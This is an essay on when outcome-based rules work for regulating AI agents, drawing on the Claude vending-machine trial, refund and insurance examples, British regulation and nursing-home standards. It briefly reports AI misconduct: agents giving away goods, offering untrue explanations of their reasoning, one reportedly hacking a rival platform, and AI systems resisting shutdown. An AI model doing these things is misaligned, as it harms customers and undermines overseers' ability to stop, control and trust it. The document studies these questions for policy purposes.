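# When outcome-based rules work and fail for AI agents

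## What outcome-based rules are and why agents are a hard case

An outcome-based rule states a result that a regulated firm must achieve or avoid, and lets the firm choose how. For example, a cap on the sulphur dioxide leaving a factory chimney lets the owner fit a filter, burn cleaner fuel or run the plant less. A prescriptive rule specifies the action, design or equipment that the firm must use, such as a particular filter on every chimney. A management-based rule requires the firm to analyse its own risks, plan controls and follow the plan. Regulators of finance, pollution and workplace safety know all three types well, but have much less experience of applying them to AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, chooses its own steps and uses tools to act on outside systems, for example to send emails, place orders or move money.

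*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a 2025 trial in which the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small vending machine in its office. Claude had to stock what employees wanted, set prices, manage the inventory and make a profit. It sourced speciality drinks and adjusted its stock to people's tastes. But it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and at one point offered to deliver products "in person", wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Claude lost money over the month. In a later trial, with improved models and a second agent as "CEO", the office shop did much better, but the same system at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

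Suppose a consumer regulator wanted to stop shops like this one from misleading customers. It could prescribe the design, for example by requiring that a human approve every message about delivery or that the agent pick its answers from a list. It could require a risk plan, in which the company running the shop works out how its agent might mislead people, sets up controls and keeps checking them. Or it could prohibit false statements to customers about goods or delivery and let the company decide how to prevent them.

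The blazer episode shows why it is attractive for a rule to name the result. Someone drafting a design rule for vending agents would have thought about prices and refunds, but probably not about an agent planning to appear in person wearing a tie. A rule that names the result covers that case even though nobody predicted it. But it would not have helped Anthropic prevent the episode, because Anthropic presumably had not predicted it either.

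### Four types of rule

The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 report on safety rules for high-hazard industries, sorts rules more finely, by whether they require a means or an end and whether they target one contributor to a problem ("micro") or the whole problem ("macro"). American car regulation has both micro and macro rules. Hundreds of separate safety standards each address one factor in crashes, such as lighting, stability or braking. Fuel-economy law sets an average for a manufacturer's whole fleet, without addressing weight or engine size. Combining the two distinctions gives four types of rule.

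| Type | What the rule commands | Example from the National Academies | A version for the vending agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-means | A specific action or piece of equipment | Install a particular type of valve | A human approves every discount |
| Micro-ends | A result at one point on the path to harm | An electrical component passes a test for shock resistance | The agent never spends more than its operator has authorised |
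| Macro-means | A way of managing the overall risk | Establish and execute a safety management programme | The operator analyses how the agent could harm customers and plans controls |
| Macro-ends | The ultimate result | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards | Customers come to no harm through the agent |

Prescriptive rules are micro-means, management-based rules are macro-means, and outcome-based rules can be micro-ends or macro-ends. Everyday usage is less consistent. The National Academies list "performance-based regulation" under both micro-ends and macro-means, because some professionals use the phrase for rules that require a management programme but no particular performance.

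A property-based standard is an outcome-based rule that requires a deployed agent to have a certain property, such as staying within its granted permissions, without prescribing how to build the agent. It is a micro-ends rule. Exceeding permissions is only one route to harm, so a firm can meet the standard and still have a bad result. For example, Claude had authority to set prices, so it could sell metal cubes at a loss without exceeding its permissions.

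Every type has a known weakness. Micro-means rules are easy to inspect, since an inspector can check for a valve, but a valve doesn't guarantee that there will be no explosions, and the firm cannot switch to a better device without a waiver. Micro-ends rules target something closer to the harm and let firms choose their methods, but measuring the result can be expensive or too unreliable to establish compliance. Macro-means rules suit outcomes that nobody can measure directly, provided that the firm has staff who can write a plan specific to it and the regulator has staff who can judge that plan. Macro-ends rules mostly work through liability after the event, which firms discount because they may believe that the accident will not happen to them, that bankruptcy and insurance limit what they would pay, or that misconduct earns more than the penalty costs.

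Outcome-based rules work worst for rare catastrophes. In The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, Cary Coglianese and Thomas Menzies point out that firms would struggle to show that they had reduced the risk of something that hardly ever happens. Coglianese was a member of the committee behind the 2018 report, and Menzies was the committee's staff director. The committee saw value in management-based rules for these risks. Such rules include the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

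### Principles in British finance

Much of the evidence on broadly worded rules comes from two British regimes, one for financial firms and one for workplaces. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated British finance until 2013, put eleven very short Principles for Businesses at the head of its rulebook. Principle 6 requires a firm to "pay due regard to the interests of its customers and treat them fairly", according to the copy in *The Principles*, kept online by a successor body, the Prudential Regulation Authority. Others require integrity, adequate financial resources, and reasonable care in organising the business. Principles-based regulation means regulating through broad duties like these, which firms and supervisors interpret case by case. The legal scholar Julia Black notes in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (2010) that the FSA also had more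 detailed rules, which ran to several thousand pages.

*Making a success of Principles-based regulation* (Black, Hopper and Band, 2007) shows what a regulator gains and loses with a broader rule by writing one duty, the prompt handling of customers' orders, in different ways. A bright-line rule would require firms to execute all orders of under 10,000 securities within one business day. Anyone can apply that, but a firm can escape it by bundling orders together, and some customers would do better if the firm took longer. A detailed rule, with definitions of "customer" and "order" and a list of exceptions, can fit the purpose better, but it is harder to apply and still leaves gaps. Principle 6, the broad requirement to treat customers fairly, also covers order handling. It stays closest to the purpose and leaves little room for evasion, but it is certain only if the firm, the regulator and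 any court already agree on what fair treatment means.

The FSA published four reasons for relying more on principles in a 2007 paper, which Black summarises:

- **Effectiveness.** Detailed rules had failed to prevent misconduct such as the mis-selling of retail financial products.
- **Durability.** Rules about outcomes adapt to a changing market better than prescriptive ones.
- **Accessibility.** Senior managers and small firms can find their way through a few principles more easily than through a mass of requirements.
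- **Substantive compliance.** A large volume of detail draws firms towards the letter of the rules and away from their spirit.

The effectiveness argument is weaker than it looks, because the failure of detailed rules is not evidence that broad ones succeed. The durability argument applies most directly to AI. Black also describes a motive that is missing from the list. London was using principles to compete with New York for financial business.

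Most of the Principles describe conduct rather than outcomes. Under the guidance in the FSA's *PRIN Principles for Businesses*, the regulator had to show that a firm was at fault in some way, and a firm did not breach the principle on management and control merely because it failed to prevent unforeseeable risks. A firm could still have duties in circumstances nobody had anticipated, because the same guidance extended the Principles to "new or unforeseen situations".

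The FSA first set explicit outcomes in 2006, when it defined six for its Treating Customers Fairly programme. One was that products should perform as firms had led consumers to expect. Black and colleagues remarked at the time that it was unclear how the FSA would measure any of them. After the financial crisis of 2007–08 discredited its supervision, the FSA began to call itself "outcomes-focused" but kept the same eleven Principles. Its successor for conduct, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), added a twelfth, set out in *PRIN 2.1 The Principles*, which requires a firm to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers".

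### The general duty in safety law

British safety law moved towards broad duties because its detailed rules had stopped working. In 1970, when about 1,000 people a year were dying at work, the government appointed a committee under Lord Robens, chairman of the National Coal Board, to review workplace safety. In its 1972 report, which *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022) revisits, the committee blamed "too much law of the wrong type". There were nine groups of statutes, with nearly 500 sets of regulations under them. A new regulation took an average of five years from first draft to adoption, and one took fifteen. Only one in six of the accidents that employers reported under the Factories Act involved a breach of a specific regulation, so full compliance would not have prevented most of them. The committee concluded that technology was changing faster than the rules and that the primary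 responsibility belonged to "those who create the risks and those who work with them".

There were too few inspectors as well. In a House of Lords debate in January 1973, recorded in Hansard as *safety and health at work*, a speaker cited the Chief Inspector's figure of 638 inspectors for 198,000 factories, about 310 factories each. The speaker thought the chance of being caught was far too small to motivate anybody. The Trades Union Congress wanted more inspectors and higher fines, and opposed replacing specific requirements with a general duty of care. According to the historian Christopher Sirrs, whom Ashton quotes, the committee quickly dismissed the proposal on inspectors and fines.

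Parliament largely followed Robens. Under the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, every employer must ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees at work "so far as is reasonably practicable", and owes a similar duty to members of the public whom the business may put at risk. In a goal-setting regime like this one, the law sets a general duty to reduce risk and the firm must show how it meets that duty. The Act immediately covered more workers. Sirrs (2016), in *Risk, Responsibility and Robens*, puts the number outside the old piecemeal system at 5 to 8 million.

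"Reasonably practicable" is more exact than it sounds. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, takes its definition from a Court of Appeal judgment of 1949. The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice (money, time or trouble) needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A precaution is therefore still compulsory when the sacrifice is somewhat greater than the risk. Under section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, the accused must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, whereas the FSA bore the burden of proof itself. When nobody can explain what an agent did, the burden of proof may well decide the case.

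### What an agent changes

The financial and safety regimes both developed around people who could foresee and control the risks of their work. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that agents make risks harder both to foresee and to control. They distinguish goal autonomy, which only the human user has, from solution autonomy, which the user hands to the agent. For example, the user tells the agent to run a shop at a profit, and the agent works out the steps, revises them as information comes in, recruits other AI systems to help, and deals directly with suppliers and customers.

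Managers do something similar when they give a new employee a goal, and firms have always been responsible for what their employees do. Reed and colleagues think the analogy fails because an agent's decisions do not come from anything like a human thought process. An agent may mistake correlation for cause, or accept risks that its user would refuse, in ways that are hard to spot beforehand. When asked afterwards for its reasons, it gives a plausible explanation that may not be true. They also cite a July 2026 report in The Times that an OpenAI agent had hacked a rival platform by itself.

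An agent is also much harder to test than an electrical component that has to pass a shock test, because the agent's behaviour can change after testing. Reed and colleagues borrow the term "runtime behavioural drift" for the way an agent's conduct shifts as its interactions accumulate. Because of this drift, a test result from March may not predict how the agent will behave in June. Behaviour can also change with the setting, as it did when the vending agent moved from Anthropic's office to a newspaper's.

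Knowledge of the system is also split among companies. The developer trains the model, the integrator adapts it into a product, and the operator puts the agent to work and answers to the regulator. (Reed and colleagues call the integrator the "deployer", a word that the EU's AI Act applies to the operator.) Suppose a bank uses an agent to handle complaints. The developer knows how its model tends to fail but knows nothing about the bank's complaints desk. The integrator, often a smaller and less technically capable company, has customised a model it did not build. The bank knows exactly what it wants done but may not know about the failures the developer found in testing. Companies withhold some of this information because it is commercially confidential. Other information is missing because a company has created a risk without noticing, or because the risk appears only when the components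 run together at the bank.

Section 6 of the 1974 Act partly remedies this. It requires those who design, make, import or supply articles for use at work to test them, to give adequate information to the people they supply, and to send revisions when a serious risk becomes known. A similar duty on AI developers and integrators would help where one company has knowledge that another needs. It would do much less about risks that arise from the combination, because section 6 covers only matters within a supplier's control and excludes risks that could not reasonably be foreseen.

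### The case for and against

The main argument for applying outcome-based rules to agents is Robens's point that methods change faster than anyone can prescribe them. A rule such as "do not mislead customers" needs no amendment when a new model comes out. The AI Act is a recent example of the problem with prescribing methods. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 and it entered into force in August 2024, before agents were in wide use. In June 2026 the EU postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act rests on tacit assumptions that systems have clear boundaries at deployment, fairly stable risks and well-defined roles, and that agents fit none of these assumptions well. Reed and colleagues add that a regulator can easily check whether a firm has completed the Act's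 required processes, but that completing them makes a system safer only if legislators guessed correctly which processes to require.

Under a rule about results, an operator also can't escape responsibility by saying that no human made the decision. The Dutch tax authority tried this defence after its automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. Reed and colleagues report that the Dutch data protection authority rejected the argument because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for what follows. That system was far simpler than an agent, but the same reasoning applies, since the operator chose to let the agent decide.

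However, an agent's results may be hard to foresee, and a strict duty would hold the operator liable even for conduct it could neither predict nor control. Reed and colleagues find that apparently absolute duties in data protection and finance become something like "due diligence" in practice, because regulators are lenient with firms that followed their guidance and because even a good governance system can only reduce risk. An outcome-based rule for agents could likewise turn into a management-based rule. This shift may be worse for agents than for older technology, since the guidance that would define diligence does not yet exist. The UK regulators that Reed and colleagues studied had got only as far as research papers and consultations.

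Results may also be hard to see or to attribute. Careful monitoring produces evidence that can be used against the firm, so operators have some reason not to look closely. When a failure does come to light, it may have resulted from choices by several companies, each reasonable on its own. I think this problem is too broad for a rule's wording alone to solve. It is worst for macro-ends duties such as "deliver good outcomes", where the regulator has to trace a customer's loss back through all the companies involved.

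A narrower property is easier to check. With a complete log of an agent's actions, a reviewer can determine whether it exceeded its permissions without knowing why it acted or which company caused the violation. But someone still has to write the permissions down, because an instruction like "run the shop at a profit" doesn't specify them.

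## Turning a goal into a property that can be tested

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and sends money back to their cards. A regulator wants every such agent to meet the standard "acts only within the authority granted to it". Turning the public goal into a test takes six drafting steps, and people can disagree about each one.

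| Step | For the refund agent | What people could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Public goal | Shops treat customers fairly | How much cost fairness to one customer justifies |
| Outcome | Customers who are owed a refund get one, and nobody else does | Who is owed a refund when the facts are unclear |
| Property | The agent acts only within the authority granted to it | Who can grant authority, and in what form |
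| Measure | The share of refunds in the log that broke the shop's written limits | Whether promises and blocked attempts count |
| Threshold | At most 1 refund in 10,000 | Whether overpaying by £1 is as bad as overpaying by £5,000 |
| Scope of use | Refunds by web chat on orders under £200 | Whether the result still holds after a change of model |

The third step leaves out much of the outcome. An agent that refuses every request never exceeds its authority, but customers who are owed money don't get it. The regulator would need another standard for wrongful refusals or have to leave them to ordinary consumer law.

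The drafter also has to define what counts as authority. Perhaps the shop's written policy lets the agent refund up to £100 for faulty goods, while the payment account lets it send up to £1,000. An agent that refunds £400 breaks the policy but stays within its technical permissions. The drafter can make the written policy decisive, but the policy will have gaps. It may be unclear whether a kettle that works but is very loud is faulty, whether a manager who types "please sort this customer out" gives the agent new authority, or whether the agent may refund a £120 kettle in two payments of £60.

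Another problem is that the shop writes its own policy. If the policy is "resolve complaints as you see fit", almost nothing the agent does can exceed its authority. The regulator could require every grant of authority to include a maximum amount, the permitted reasons for a refund and the people who may make exceptions. The outcome-based standard probably can't work without this small prescriptive rule.

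A payment log records money leaving the account, but not a message in which the agent tells a customer that £300 is on its way. The customer may rely on that message, so the drafter has to decide whether a promise counts as an act. It is harder to classify a blocked attempt, such as a £400 refund that the payment system stops, because the agent tried to exceed its authority but the shop's system as a whole did not exceed it. Since the standard applies to the deployed system, it makes sense to count completed refunds over the limit as breaches and blocked attempts as warnings.

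A threshold of zero is the easiest to write, but a shop that makes a million refunds a year would almost certainly miss it. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 would allow that shop 100 breaches a year. They might all be trivial, or one might empty the account, so the drafter may want a second limit on the money involved. The scope defines which uses the result covers. If the shop later lets the agent change delivery addresses, the old result doesn't show that the agent will respect its limits on that task.

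### Which properties are easiest to test

In *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI*, Sarkar (2026) sorts the evidence about an agent's conduct into three kinds. A program can check some things by itself, such as whether a regulation the agent cites exists. Other checks need someone to label the right answer first, such as whether the agent should have passed a case to a human. The rest depend on a judgement of quality, which Sarkar's system gets from another AI model.

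The authority standard needs a mix of these. A program can compare a refund with a £100 limit, but somebody has to label the loud kettle as faulty or not. Regulators might also want three other properties, which differ a lot in how easy they are to test.

**The operator can stop the agent.** This property is the easiest to test. The tester gives a stop order and times how long the agent keeps acting. The drafter still has to say whether "stopped" covers helper agents that the first agent recruited and refunds already queued at the bank. The tester should also give the order during a task, because *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) cites research in which AI systems resisted attempts to shut them down. A stop control also helps only if someone notices that the agent needs to be stopped.

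**A reviewer can trace each action to a responsible party.** The Mills Review, a 2026 report for the FCA on AI in retail finance, concluded that an agent's actions, their results and the authority behind them must be clear to the regulator and to customers (quoted in Reed and colleagues). A program can easily check that the log lists, for every payment, the agent's identity, the permission it used and the business it acted for. But a reviewer cannot determine from any log whether the developer, the integrator or the operator was at fault. The property becomes testable if the standard makes the operator answerable in every case and leaves the operator to recover its losses from suppliers.

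**The agent's error rate is no worse than a competent human's.** This property is the hardest to test because the tester needs a set of cases with correct answers, people who count as competent, and their results on the same cases. Few shops have measured their refund clerks this way, and experts may disagree about the right answers. But this property also covers wrongful refusals, which the authority standard misses.

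Boddy and Joseph propose regulating how much agency a system has, which is further from the outcome. They divide agency into the rigidity of a system's preferences, its independence from human oversight and its persistence in pursuing goals. They would measure each with probes, simple statistical models that detect a concept in the AI model's internal activity, and regulators could then set a ceiling for each industry. An agent would find it harder to fake its internal activity than its answers. But the proposal still needs testing, and nobody has yet shown which level of persistence is dangerous in a refund agent, so a regulator could measure agency precisely and still learn little about harm to customers.

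Sarkar tried to turn 16 financial-conduct principles drawn from the FCA's Handbook into test criteria. They include suitability, transparency and knowing the limits of one's competence. The agent can look up regulations, cite them, answer a question or pass it to a qualified human. A program checks the citations and the format of the answer. Labels mark which questions the agent should have passed on, such as requests for a legal opinion. An AI judge decides whether the answer follows a sample of the principles, and gives 1.0 for yes, 0.6 for partly and 0.3 for no. Even an answer that fails gets 0.3, so the strictness of the standard depends partly on how the scores are set.

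The results were unstable when Sarkar ran nominally the same model twice on the same eight questions. In one run the model declined to answer every question it should have declined, and in the other only half of them. With so few questions, one or two cases can make that difference, and Sarkar treats the instability as the main finding. A separate set of fixed checks, which blocked any answer without a citation, was never triggered in these runs, partly because the model always cited something when it answered. A citation was easy to test for, but it was a poor proxy for a well-founded answer.

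### Who should fill in the detail, and when

Somebody has to decide about the loud kettle and the split payment, either before the agent acts or after a customer complains. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) uses this timing to distinguish rules from standards. A rule gets its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards, when a court or regulator applies it to what they did. This distinction is separate from how simple or complex the law is. "Acts only within the authority granted to it" is a standard if the regulator leaves the open questions for later, and becomes more like a rule as the drafter fixes the measure and the threshold.

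Rules cost more to create, because someone has to investigate and decide in advance. Standards cost more to use, because each firm has to work out what the law requires of it and each adjudicator has to do so again. Frequency decides which is cheaper overall. Let *F* be the extra cost of working out the content in advance, *s* the cost of applying the standard to one case, *r* the cost of applying the rule to one case, and *N* the number of cases. The rule is cheaper when

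*N* × (*s* − *r*) > *F*

Suppose a detailed refund rule costs £450,000 more to write than a broad standard, and each disputed refund costs £2 to settle under the rule and £20 under the standard. The rule saves £18 a case, so it pays for itself after 25,000 cases. If there were only ten disputes a year, the rule would not be worth writing.

Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with the law if they can easily find out what it requires before they act. This matters for AI agents because an operator can build a clear limit into the software, but can't build in a decision that a tribunal hasn't made yet.

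Agents make the same kinds of decision in huge numbers, which favours detailed rules. But a regulator would have to rewrite those rules whenever new technology made them obsolete, which for agents may happen every year or two. And although refunds are frequent within one shop, shops differ in what they sell and promise, so a single rule would fit many of them badly. Under the authority standard, the regulator instead writes one broad sentence, and each shop writes the detailed limits that its own agent will apply thousands of times. The details are still set in advance, as Kaplow's reasoning recommends for frequent cases, but by the party that knows the business.

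### Broad standards in nursing homes

The usual objection to broad standards is that two inspectors will read them differently. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, tested this in nursing homes. In 1987 Australia introduced 31 outcome standards for nursing homes, after negotiations among governments, the industry, unions and consumer groups. One reads "The dignity of residents is respected by nursing home staff". Critics called them motherhood statements, and the two researchers at first agreed. The United States had more than 500 federal standards by 1986, and many states added their own, so most American inspectors were checking over a thousand.

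In the Australian study, a single experienced nurse visited each of about 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria at the same time as the official team of two or three inspectors. The nurse and the team did not discuss the standards during the visit, and then separately rated each one as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". They agreed far more often than the researchers had expected. Even on whether a home had a "homelike environment", they gave the same rating in 88% of homes, and in 94% after comparing notes. For the total score across all 31 standards, the reliability coefficient was 0.93, where 1 is perfect consistency.

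Earlier American studies had found much less agreement. In 20 Wisconsin homes, state and federal teams together found 437 deficiencies and agreed on 8% of them. In 21 Tennessee homes, a second team cited a quarter of the regulations that the first team had cited a day earlier.

These figures exaggerate the contrast. The American percentages count only the problems that inspectors cited, while the Australian ones also include every standard that both sides rated as met. Braithwaite and Braithwaite show that easy agreement on good homes does not explain the Australian result, since fewer than half the homes met 12 of the standards and the raters agreed just as well on failures. But the two sets of numbers still measure different things. The timing of the visits also matters, since the Wisconsin ones were a month apart on average. The fairest comparison is with an American study that had both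 teams in the home at once, where both cited 58% of the deficiencies, which leaves a smaller gap.

The best evidence that a short list helps may come from within the United States. Two-person teams in Wisconsin rated homes on just 11 criteria with a reliability of 0.78, although their ratings hardly matched the number of deficiencies that government inspectors had recorded.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite also observed 103 inspections in the two countries, and they base their explanation mostly on these. No American inspector could keep so many standards in mind. One said that inspectors used 10% of the state regulations repeatedly and most of the others never. The detailed rules gave inspectors more discretion, because teams tended to decide that something was wrong and then search for a regulation to cite. The same fault could produce three citations or none. Australian teams could discuss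 the evidence on each of the 31 standards, and had to explain each rating to the home's managers. Ninety-three percent of the directors of nursing had taken a course on the standards. The Australian success therefore came from discussion and training as well as brevity, and a regulator who copied only the short list should not expect the same agreement.

The researchers admit that all the studies were small and had design flaws. They also doubt that inspectors in different Australian states would have agreed with each other. A more serious problem is that inspectors can agree and still be wrong. The Australian inspectors consistently found only the problems that "shallow digging" can expose. American inspectors watched nurses hand out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more, which the Australian inspectors did not pick up.

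A refund agent needs different inspections for a broad standard, such as treating customers fairly, and a narrow property, such as not sending refunds to fraudsters. Supervisors who talk to customers and compare cases could probably agree on whether a shop treats people fairly. But they would not find the one refund in 5,000 that went to a fraudster unless they went through the log.

### What guidance does to a broad duty

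An outcome-based rule seems to remove the problem of AI autonomy, because the firm is responsible for the result even if no human made the decision. The Dutch tax authority was held responsible in this way. Reed and colleagues trace the reasoning to European data protection law, under which letting an agent decide how to process personal data is a decision about the means of processing. In March 2023 the Italian regulator temporarily banned ChatGPT on similar reasoning, because the system was putting personal data into its answers without legal grounds.

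The duty starts to soften towards "due diligence" once the regulator publishes guidance. Reed and colleagues cite enforcement policies stating or implying that a firm that followed the guidance need only put things right for the future. They place the resulting duty above reasonable care but well below an absolute obligation. Their evidence is mainly the wording of official policies, so it does not show how often regulators have chosen not to penalise firms.

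In the refund example, the guidance might advise shops to review a sample of the log every week. The agent then breaches its limits and sends £40,000 to fraudsters. The shop shows the regulator its weekly reviews to prove that it followed the guidance. The regulator asks for better controls and closes the case, even though the agent plainly failed the standard.

A regulator can't avoid this just by publishing nothing. Black explains that a firm under a broad duty may read its obligations differently from the regulator. The regulator can make such a mistake less likely by issuing guidance, or reduce the consequences for the firm by accepting due diligence as a defence. If it punishes every minor infraction, firms will demand detailed rules to protect themselves, and those rules will replace the broad duty.

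The regulator has some choice over what the guidance covers. Guidance that explains the measure, for instance that a promise to a customer counts as a refund, clarifies the standard without weakening it. Guidance on how hard a firm must try tends to become an excuse, particularly if the industry writes it.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends moving from broad requirements to specific ones when regulating the developers of the most advanced AI models. Regulation should start mainly with high-level principles, such as that systems should be safe and secure, while regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply. Meanwhile, governments should urgently build up regulators' expertise. As good practice becomes clearer, more of the requirements should become specific rules, such as a fixed protocol for testing whether a model has dangerous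 capabilities.

Schuett and colleagues' advice assumes that the risks are poorly understood and change fast, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them but have incentives that differ from the public's. It also assumes that regulators have limited expertise and information and are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can cope with uncertainty about what they must do. If these assumptions are wrong, Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules may be better from the start. The last assumption is doubtful for a small shop with a refund agent. A large AI company can pay lawyers to work out what "safe and secure" means, but the shop would probably prefer a list of specific requirements.

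American nursing-home regulation suggests another difficulty with adding rules as practice matures, which is that they accumulate. According to Braithwaite and Braithwaite, the list of standards grew long because everyone wanted more precision. Homes complained of inconsistent ratings, consumer groups thought vague standards were unenforceable, and legislators wanted to limit inspectors' discretion. So one broad standard became two narrower ones, and each of those became three, with each split looking reasonable on its own. A regulator that follows Schuett and colleagues would also need a way to remove rules, such as an expiry date on each.

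Early official work on agents has been broad. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's powers before deploying it and to keep humans accountable for what it does. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026 that covers agents' security and identity, among other subjects. Neither began by setting a pass mark that could be used to test a refund agent.

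### As good as a competent human

Many duties require reasonable care or best efforts, and courts judge these by asking what another person would have done. Reed and colleagues point out that a judge can't imagine being an AI system. Where people have already measured human performance, as in reading medical scans, a regulator can make it the minimum standard and raise that standard as systems improve. Most work has no such measurements, so Reed and colleagues propose that an agent do at least as well as a human would in the same situation, judged on evidence from people who do that work. They allow an exception for scarce services, since the public might accept a diagnostic system slightly worse than a specialist if it saved a long wait.

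The proposal is practical because an experienced refund clerk can identify which of the agent's decisions a good clerk would not have made. It also keeps the operator's risk about the same, because employers already accept that an employee may go rogue. Microsoft, which sells AI agents, funded the work, and a standard that treats a rogue agent like a rogue employee is convenient for sellers. But Reed and colleagues also want to extend regulation to AI suppliers, which sellers would find less welcome.

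The comparison leaves out how errors spread. A clerk who misunderstands the refund policy affects only their own customers until a colleague notices, but an agent that misunderstands it may give every customer the same wrong answer on the same day, and so may agents at other shops that use the same model. An agent could therefore match a clerk's average error rate and still do far more damage in its worst week. Reed and colleagues discuss correlated behaviour as a risk to whole systems, but their standard compares one agent with one person.

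British law on self-driving vehicles deals with part of this problem. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles*, requires the Secretary of State to prepare principles for assessing whether a vehicle can travel autonomously and safely. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A manufacturer can't meet this standard just by showing that its cars crash less often than the average person, because ordinary crash statistics include drunk and exhausted drivers. The principles must also aim to make roads in Great Britain safer overall than they would be without these vehicles, an effect that a comparison with one driver would leave out.

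The Act gives no measure or threshold for either aim. In June 2026 the government began consulting on draft principles. Its announcement, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, groups them under five themes: vehicle control, perceiving and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. There are ten draft principles, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and the consultation ran until 9 September 2026.

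The consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* explains that the principles are mainly for deciding whether to authorise a vehicle, though the regulator might also consider them when it investigates an incident or issues a sanction. They do not cover the moment when the vehicle hands control back to a person, who may not be ready to drive. The government will address that handover elsewhere. The UK Government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gave the second half of 2027 as the target for the secondary legislation needed to put automated vehicles on the road.

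The human standard is relatively easy to apply to driving because drivers have to pass a test, the traffic rules are written down, and the police and insurers record crashes. Refund clerks have none of this, so a regulator that wanted to hold refund agents to a competent clerk's error rate would first have to find out what that rate is.

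## Measuring whether a deployed agent has the property

A limit such as 1 failure in 10,000 only works if somebody can count the failures. Suppose an insurance broker uses an AI agent to sell travel policies, and the regulator requires every policy to suit the customer who buys it. A customer with a heart condition asks the agent to insure a trip to Spain. The agent doesn't ask about health and sells a policy that excludes existing conditions. The regulator's figures will include this failure correctly only if a log records the sale, someone recognises it as a failure, the broker reports it and the regulator counts it against the right total.

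### From the sale to the regulator's figures

The log probably contains the conversation, the price and the policy number, but not the customer's heart condition, because the customer never mentioned it. This kind of log is good enough to check whether a refund agent stayed within its limits, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a sale suited the customer's circumstances.

Most customers who buy the wrong policy never need to claim, so they never learn that it would not have paid. The others find out when the insurer refuses a claim, perhaps a year after the sale, and by then the broker may have replaced the model. Other losses are too small for each customer to notice. If the agent steers two million customers to a policy that costs £3 more than an equivalent one, they lose £6 million together, but hardly anyone complains about £3. To find the pattern, the broker would have to compare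 thousands of sales with the alternatives on offer.

Some people don't know they dealt with an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that most do not disclose by default, to users or third parties, that they are AI. A customer who thinks an employee forgot to ask about health will complain about the employee, and the broker may record the complaint as a staff training issue.

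Reviewers can also miss failures when they rely on someone else's account. American companies that run cars with automated driving systems (ADS) report each crash to the government in a written narrative and in fixed fields, such as whether an airbag went off. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had an AI model read the narratives and judge whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. In 18% of the crashes where the fixed fields recorded an airbag deployment, the narrative left out the airbag and the model judged the crash too minor to report to the police. The same happened in 7.5% of the crashes with a recorded injury.

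The companies' framing also influenced the model. In 26 crashes, the points of contact showed that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle. The model was instructed to judge by the contact alone, but it reached that conclusion in only 7 of them. A broker that uses one AI model to review another's sales should therefore give the reviewer the original conversation and the customer's details rather than the agent's summary.

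A count of failures means little without the number of opportunities to fail. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares incidents involving self-driving cars in a public database with the miles such cars drove in California. The number of incidents rose slightly over time, while the number per million miles fell. This shows that dividing by exposure, in this case miles driven, can reverse the direction of a trend. It doesn't show that the cars became safer, because neither trend was statistically significant and the database included incidents outside California.

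### Satisfied customers with unsuitable products

Since suitability is hard to observe, firms tend to measure something easier. Under the FSA's Treating Customers Fairly programme, many British firms offered the regulator scores from their existing customer satisfaction surveys as proof of fair treatment. The FSA did not accept the scores as sufficient, because a customer can be happy with the service and still have bought the wrong product.

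The buyer with the heart condition would probably give the agent five stars. The agent was quick and polite, and the price was low, partly because the policy covered so little. Customers can judge the parts of a sale they see, but suitability often depends on exclusions they haven't read and events that haven't happened yet. Customer ratings can also be too low. Someone refused a loan they couldn't afford may be furious with the lender, even though it made the right decision.

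Trust has the same weakness as satisfaction. Around 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, according to consumer research reported in *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), but few people realise that the formal routes to compensation will not apply. These users may be content with the advice because they don't know they lack this protection. If the advice turns out badly, their losses may not appear in official complaint figures either.

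A better way to test suitability is to sample sales, collect the facts about each customer and have a qualified person compare those facts with the product sold. The reviewer should judge each sale on what the agent knew or should have asked at the time, because a suitable investment can lose money and an unsuitable one can do well. Low satisfaction scores can still help in choosing which sales to review.

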